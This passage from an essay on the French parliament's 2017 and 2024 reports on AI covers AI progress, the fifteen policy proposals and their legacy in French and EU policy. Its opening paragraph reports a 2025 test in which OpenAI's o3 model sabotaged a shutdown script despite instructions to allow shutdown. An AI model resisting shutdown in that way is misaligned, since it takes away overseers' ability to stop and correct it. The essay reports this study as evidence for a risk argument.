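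There is now some evidence of the behaviour that the 2015 paper described. In May 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies AI risks, gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down before it finished. In 7 runs out of 100, the model sabotaged the script, although it had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, and the most likely explanation is that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks. But that explanation fits the paper's argument, in which the problem arises without the system wanting to survive or being aware of anything.

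### Cats, chess and theorems

The remark about cats and dogs is now the most outdated. Other programs could already tell them apart in 2017, but the rapporteurs' point was that no single system could do this, play Go and talk. In 2026 one general-purpose model can hold a conversation, describe a photograph, write software and work on open problems in mathematics. Such models still make mistakes that a person would not, and they do not prove that superintelligence is close, but the narrowness of AI systems is no longer a reason to think it is far away.

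The claim about chess was outdated within a few years of the report, if it was not already. It goes back to tournaments in the mid-2000s that allowed computer help. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won one of these tournaments in 2005, against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, which permits the programs, the top players now draw nearly every game.

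Go gives the rapporteurs a little more support. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program by slowly surrounding its stones, which the program failed to detect. Researchers had found this weakness using another program. The win favours augmented intelligence because it combined the work of people and a machine, but it also shows that a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail in ways its makers did not expect.

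Mathematics is a better test of the partnership, because the problems are new. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By that account they were still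 partners, but the human contribution shrank as the work went on.

The rapporteurs said they also found the objections of Roger Penrose, another critic of the idea that thinking is computation, convincing. Penrose argued that mathematical insight shows the mind can do something no program can. The program's proof does not refute that argument, which relies on a theorem about the limits of formal systems, but it does make research mathematics a much less convincing example of work only a human mind can do.

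### AI that speeds up AI research

Good's explosion requires machines that improve machines. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found an early form of this at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Later that month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that public models could succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure had been about one hour in March 2025, on an earlier and easier set of tasks.

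In Bostrom's terms, the machines now supply part of the effort *O*. The findings do not show that the resistance *R* will stay low enough for a runaway, and a doubling of pace is far from one. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Still, evaluators now try to measure the process that the rapporteurs mentioned only in a footnote.

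Some informed people still doubt that AI progress will end in superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended ones. That gap is a good reason for caution about the Riemann proof and about METR's figures, which come mostly from work that is easy to check.

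Yann LeCun told the press in 2016 that machines would gradually become more intelligent and amplify human intelligence, with no sudden break. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He still expects machines to surpass people one day, but not through language models alone. He and Kapoor and his colleagues offer stronger arguments than the report does, because theirs are testable claims about what present methods can do.

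### The 2024 report

After ChatGPT's release, the Office returned to the subject. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) called general AI that would surpass human abilities an uncertain hypothesis, a milder verdict than "pure fantasy". It considered the hypothesis's scientific foundations fragile and gave scaling laws as the example. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a model's errors fall as its developers add computing power. In a well-known version from 2020, the error in predicting text is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation lowers the error by about 11%. No theory guarantees that the pattern will continue, and developers cannot tell from a lower error which new abilities a model will gain. "Fragile" is therefore a reasonable description, although developers have since found other ways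 to improve their models, such as training them on problems with checkable answers.

On existential risk, Sabatou and colleagues contrast Musk, who fears it, with LeCun, who thought that AI in 2024 still had no common sense and no real capacity to act by itself. Two years later, AI agents often finish a day's software work unaided, so his claim about AI's capacity to act is already out of date.

When Senator Corinne Narassiguin presented this part to her colleagues, she went further and called general AI distant as well as uncertain, according to the minutes (OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »*, 2024). She added that people who fear an existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions, such as Musk's plan to join people to machines. She objected to these solutions as a kind of denial of human nature, much as the rapporteurs had in 2017. Musk may favour such solutions,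 but Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, both take the risk seriously and instead want governments to regulate the companies that build AI.

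## The fifteen proposals and what followed

De Ganay and Gillot offered their proposals as contributions to a wider debate. They set no deadlines and made no cost estimates of their own.

| No. | Aim | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controlled | Avoid heavy legal constraints on AI research; make any rules European or international |
| 2 | Controlled | Favour safe, transparent and fair algorithms and robots; draw up a charter |
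| 3 | Controlled | Teach AI ethics in specialised university courses |
| 4 | Controlled | Give a national ethics institute the task of leading public debate |
| 5 | Controlled | Help workers adapt through continuing training |
| 6 | Useful | Strengthen basic and public research, in cooperation with companies |
| 7 | Useful | Build European champions and keep supporting small firms |
| 8 | Useful | Steer research investment towards socially useful discoveries |
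| 9 | Useful | Offer more university courses in AI; create at least one centre of excellence in France |
| 10 | Useful | Hold more national prize competitions for researchers |
| 11 | Useful | Improve diversity and the place of women in AI research |
| 12 | Demystified | Teach computing, with some AI, in primary and secondary schools |
| 13 | Demystified | Inform the public through campaigns, an international fair and television |
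| 14 | Demystified | Prepare the public for the practical consequences of AI and robots |
| 15 | Demystified | Watch for sensational and alarmist uses of the idea of AI |

### Free research, safe machines

The rapporteurs feared that strict national rules would discourage AI research in France. They also refused to apply the precautionary principle broadly. Under that principle, which France added to its constitution in 2005 for environmental matters, authorities may have to act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. The rapporteurs thought that limiting research in advance would go against the scientific spirit and make France lose its place in international competition.

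Their argument does not quite fit proposal 1. The costs they mentioned, of complying with rules and bringing goods to market, fall mainly on finished products, which a legislator could regulate without restricting research. In a footnote, de Ganay and Gillot suggested that autonomous AI systems might one day have to undergo a period of tests and observation, then receive an authorisation like the one for medicines, before companies could sell them on a large scale. That would be much stricter than anything in the fifteen proposals, but they did not develop the idea.

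Proposal 2, the rapporteurs' answer to biased data, black boxes and loss of control, is the most technical. They wanted AI systems and robots to have a "red button", physical or virtual, that switches them off. They recognised that a sudden stop can itself have serious and unpredictable effects, so an operator may have to choose quickly between the harm a faulty system is doing and the harm of stopping it. Raja Chatila told them that by the time anyone needs the button, it is already too late. He wanted people to monitor systems constantly and catch any deviation early, and mentioned the electricity supply of a large city, where switching off the controller could cause a blackout.

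The rapporteurs also wanted systems to keep a log of events, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators could trace a malfunction back to the last decisions and the reasons for them. This is feasible for a program that follows written rules. A neural network's log can show the input data and the resulting decision, but not the reasons for it, because of the black-box problem.

Where a transparent method performed equally well, they wanted people to prefer it. Their example was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a probability that depends only on the variables pointing to it, its "parents". The probability of a whole situation is the product of these smaller ones:

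P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

An engineer can inspect each factor in a transparent model, such as the chance of a fever given influenza, and find the one that led to a wrong diagnosis. The preference for transparent methods would change little in image recognition or language, where none performs as well as deep learning. It could matter more for decisions based on tables of data, such as loan approvals. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple, readable models often perform as well as opaque ones on such data.

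The charter would codify these aims and limit how closely androids and chatbots may imitate living beings. Citizens should always know whether they are dealing with a machine or a person. This demand has become far more pressing since chatbots began to write fluently. The charter might also propose a ban on killer robots, though the rapporteurs thought that issue belonged in arms treaties. They were not sure that anyone could build safe, transparent and fair systems, but wanted to aim for them anyway.

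### Robots before the law

Alain Bensoussan, a lawyer whom the rapporteurs met several times, wanted robots to have their own form of legal personality. Companies already have legal personality, which lets them own property, owe money and be held liable for damage. De Ganay and Gillot asked what exactly the new legal person would be. An AI system could move from one robot body to another, so the body might be only a temporary container, and the law might have to treat the two separately. They also worried about any solution that would relieve manufacturers of their responsibilities. They concluded that the question of legal personality for robots did not yet deserve to be asked. A month before the report, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider such a status for the most advanced robots, but the Commission never proposed it.

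The rapporteurs found four sets of French liability rules that might apply when a robot causes an accident: those for defective products, for animals, for people in someone else's charge, such as children, and for things in general. Under the rules for things, whoever uses, directs and controls an object is its "guardian" and pays for the damage it causes. This is hard to apply to a robot that learns, because the owner may have trained it without really controlling it, and the designer may never have seen it at work. The rapporteurs therefore suggested that the maker of the robot's body, the designer of its AI, the owner and the user could each bear a share of the liability, depending on the circumstances. They also raised the possibility of compulsory insurance, though the French insurers' federation told them it was too early to say what was needed.

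Dividing liability among four parties does not help a victim who cannot find out which of them was at fault. European law has since dealt with part of this problem. A 2024 directive on defective products covers software, including AI, and lets a victim claim full compensation from any one of several liable companies. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025.

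### Ethics, publicity and company money

The national ethics institute in proposal 4 would lead public debate, study the unwanted side effects of AI, coordinate research on explaining algorithms and advise the authorities. De Ganay and Gillot wanted it to include social scientists, associations and campaign groups as well as AI researchers. They suggested that private companies could help pay for it, and cited as a model the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had formed in September 2016.

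The rapporteurs made almost the same suggestion about company money in proposals 8, 11, 13 and 14, yet elsewhere they had wondered whether these companies' interest in ethics was a smokescreen. An institute that advises the state on limits for an industry would struggle to appear independent if that industry partly funded it, and the rapporteurs proposed no safeguard.

The last group of proposals follows from the rapporteurs' view that fear of superintelligence was unfounded. The campaigns in proposal 13 are closer to advocacy than to teaching, since they would tell the public that AI is above all beneficial, that its risks are manageable and that strong AI remains unlikely.

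Proposal 15 goes further, because it concerns what other people say. The rapporteurs promised to respect freedom of expression and of artistic creation, but wrote that the measures could draw on existing legislation or professional codes. The steps they named are mild. The advertising industry's own regulator could check advertisements, journalism schools could teach balanced coverage of AI, and companies could sign a non-binding charter against using "AI" merely as a sales label. The charter would have addressed a real problem, because exaggerated claims about AI products mislead buyers. A legal limit on alarming portrayals would be much harder to defend, because an official would have to decide which fears are unreasonable, and some of the people the rapporteurs considered alarmist were leading AI researchers.

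### Researchers, money and champions

On research, the rapporteurs mainly objected to short and narrow funding. They wanted projects to last longer than the usual three to five years and to cut across subfields such as vision, robotics and machine learning. They had heard that government investment plans might do the opposite. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia complained to them about European funding, for which fewer than 8% of applications succeeded, and only 2% in some programmes. He said applicants had to hire specialist firms to prepare their bids, and that the result was expensive, conventional research.

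De Ganay and Gillot also wanted large labelled databases on the French language, the job market and health, provided the health data were anonymised. The only overall cost figure in the proposals came from Bertrand Braunschweig, who directed an Inria centre near Paris. He estimated that the effort would need about €100 million a year for ten years, from public and private sources combined.

For industry, the rapporteurs wanted to imitate Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries built up together, and to avoid another Quaero. France had conceived Quaero in 2004 as the basis for European search engines that could handle images, sound and video, but the project ended in 2013 with Google still dominant. The rapporteurs suspected that EU competition law, which restricts large mergers, would hinder the creation of an AI champion. Mistral, the closest thing Europe now has to one, grew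 as a private start-up rather than on the Airbus model, and in 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder.

Proposal 9 was for up to three centres of excellence, each of which could be spread over several sites. If the government would not create them, the rapporteurs wanted it to at least link existing laboratories in networks. At the time, French universities taught 138 courses in AI or related techniques each year.

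### The meeting of 14 March 2017

The sharpest disagreement was between the rapporteurs. Gillot suggested, in her own name, that the state could collect social contributions on autonomous agents that replaced human workers. In France these contributions fund pensions and health care and come largely from wages, so the system loses money when a machine takes over a job. De Ganay answered that such a levy would discourage research and innovation, and that companies already paid value-added tax and corporation tax on these activities.

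Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate for president, was campaigning for a tax on robots. Gillot told the meeting that she did not think her candidate's idea was a good solution, because it would send a negative signal to AI research. She called her own suggestion a direction for future thought. Jean-Yves Le Déaut asked where to draw the line between a robot and a machine. This is a serious difficulty, because software that lets one clerk do the work of two removes a job without obviously being an "agent". Le Déaut wanted the report to mention the loss of human work outside the proposals and leave the subject to the relevant committees. The printed version of proposal 5 contains no levy.

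Bruno Sido accepted every proposal except 5 and 11. He thought social and tax questions were outside the Office's remit, and said he knew of no sexism or rejection of diversity in science. De Ganay replied that there were more men than women in research and scientific training, and admitted he did not know how to change this. Gillot added that biased algorithms were a separate problem from recruitment.

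Senator Fabienne Keller quoted her old physics teacher, who said that the number of women in science is a product of factors that are all below one. For example, if equal numbers of men and women start out, and women are 10% less likely than men to continue at each of five stages, there will be 59 women for every 100 men at the end (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A large gap can therefore build up even if no single stage looks very unfair. Keller favoured positive discrimination.

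She and Le Déaut complained that the proposals were too national. De Ganay said that proposals 1, 2 and 7 were European in scope. Gillot agreed that Europe was the right level, but said that the Commission's staff were better at ethical charters than at the science. Le Déaut cited the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty that bans heritable changes to the human genome, and asked whether the time had come for a similar agreement on AI, perhaps supervised by UNESCO. UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and the Council of Europe, which had produced the Oviedo Convention, adopted a treaty on AI and human rights in 2024.

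Le Déaut also insisted that every robot and every machine produced by AI must remain under human control. Gillot said the red button already covered this. Le Déaut asked her to repeat the principle in the conclusion, and she agreed. The printed conclusion calls for AI that is *maîtrisée* and for control of its risks, but does not state his principle.

### From one report to a national strategy

In their conclusion, the rapporteurs, de Ganay and Gillot, made their most direct request to the government, asking it to continue the France IA plan. Ministers had set out the plan on 21 March 2017, a few weeks before the presidential election. The new government soon dropped the plan, as Sabatou and colleagues noted.

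In September 2017 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Cédric Villani, a prize-winning mathematician and newly elected deputy, to prepare a national strategy. In its foreword, Villani (2018) named the de Ganay and Gillot report among the "excellent sources" that his team had started from, along with the France IA report and the work of the data-protection authority and the COE. This shows that the team used the de Ganay and Gillot report, but not which ideas they took from it.

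When Villani presented his work to parliament on 5 April 2018, he said that de Ganay and Gillot had already insisted on the need to explain AI, and that his team was insisting on it again, according to OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018). Demystification is therefore the best-documented link between the two reports. Villani also said that everyone agreed on banning killer robots, but that nobody could define them precisely, which would make a law very difficult to write.

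Other recommendations by Villani resemble the 2017 proposals but may not have come from them. He wanted to teach ethics to engineers, raise the share of women in digital courses to 40% and create a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, which he told parliament should number four to six. Proposal 9 had called for one to three centres, but the France IA plan also included an interdisciplinary centre, so the idea was already in circulation.

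President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy in March 2018, and the government chose institutes in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy, reviewed its progress in OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* (2019). He credited the Office with starting the thinking on AI in 2017, which he said helped France take an early position internationally. This was a courtesy to his hosts, since later in the hearing he listed the France IA report first, the Office's second and Villani's third.

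Pailhès put the budget at €1.5 billion of public money for 2018 to 2022, including about €700 million for research and €400 million for defence, which the 2017 inquiry had left out. The research money came to about €140 million a year, more than Braunschweig's figure but for half as long. The new research chairs, worth between €250,000 and €1 million each, did not attract star researchers. Pailhès said that the best-known researchers in the United States or Canada could expect €5 million to €20 million.

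### Committees, classrooms and the AI Act

France now has a body somewhat like the one in proposal 4. The national bioethics committee set up a pilot committee on digital ethics in 2019, at the prime minister's request, and the government made it permanent in 2024. It gives opinions but does not coordinate research. The rapporteurs got the idea from Max Dauchet and Laurence Devillers, who had suggested an AI ethics committee to them. Devillers, Chatila and Ganascia later sat on the pilot committee. The resemblance is probably due more to the involvement of the same small group of experts than to the report.

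Since September 2019, pupils entering general and technological lycées, at about 15, have had to take a course in digital science, and those who want more can specialise in computing. But the national curriculum council had been working on a computing course since 2015, as de Ganay and Gillot noted, so proposal 12 may not have influenced the reform.

The closest counterpart to proposal 2 is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Under the Act, high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must record events automatically. The people overseeing them must be able to intervene, including by using a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. The safe-state requirement addresses the rapporteurs' worry about sudden stops. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research,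 which is in the spirit of proposal 1.

These ideas were widespread by 2017. Dauchet's commission had also recommended a way to switch systems off, and the engineers' association IEEE was working on ethical standards, so the similarity is not evidence that the French report influenced the Act. The duty to disclose has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act set the same date for most of the logging and oversight duties, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

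The Office got the European rules it had wanted, but Sabatou and colleagues, who were members of the Office, described the EU's regulation as complex and not very favourable to innovation.

### Eighteen recommendations in 2024

The 2024 report began in July 2023, when the governing bodies of both chambers asked the Office to study generative AI. Its three rapporteurs were much more critical of the government than their predecessors. Sabatou and colleagues wrote that no one was really in charge of the national strategy, because the coordinator lacked authority and the post was often vacant. They cited the national audit court, which had found in 2023 that France had continued to fall behind since 2018. France's public supercomputer Jean Zay was due to have 1,456 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 in a single machine.

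Five of their 18 recommendations concerned the AI summit that France was to host in February 2025. They wanted it to:

- look beyond risks to subjects such as education and digital sovereignty;
- put world governance of AI under the United Nations alone, in place of about ten competing projects;
- begin global regulation of the whole AI industry, from chips to applications;
- launch a European cooperation programme;
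- give parliament a part in the preparations.

The summit covered much more than safety, but its organisers had already chosen the themes. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

The other 13 recommendations were for France itself. Several update proposals from 2017, including those to train pupils, workers and the public, support interdisciplinary public research, and better organise the French AI community. The call for European champions became one for an independent French or European industry at every stage of production. Sabatou and colleagues also wanted clear objectives and leadership at the highest level of government, national talks between employers and unions, and a stronger French role in setting technical standards. They asked the state to revive Confiance.ai, a programme on trustworthy AI for industry that had cost €3.75 million a year and ended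 in 2024.

For the material that language models train on, the rapporteurs recommended that France keep control of data from French-speaking cultures and reform copyright. They did not repeat the proposal to watch for alarmist portrayals of AI.

In 2017 de Ganay asked the Office to go on following AI. He called this "proposition zéro", after the extra law that the novelist Isaac Asimov added to his rules for robots. Le Déaut reminded him that members would first have to win re-election and then wait for a referral. De Ganay kept his seat, but Gillot left the Senate that autumn. The Office held hearings on the strategy but did not publish another general report on AI for more than seven years. In their last recommendation, Sabatou and colleagues made a similar request, for a permanent mandate to monitor and evaluate the government's AI policy.
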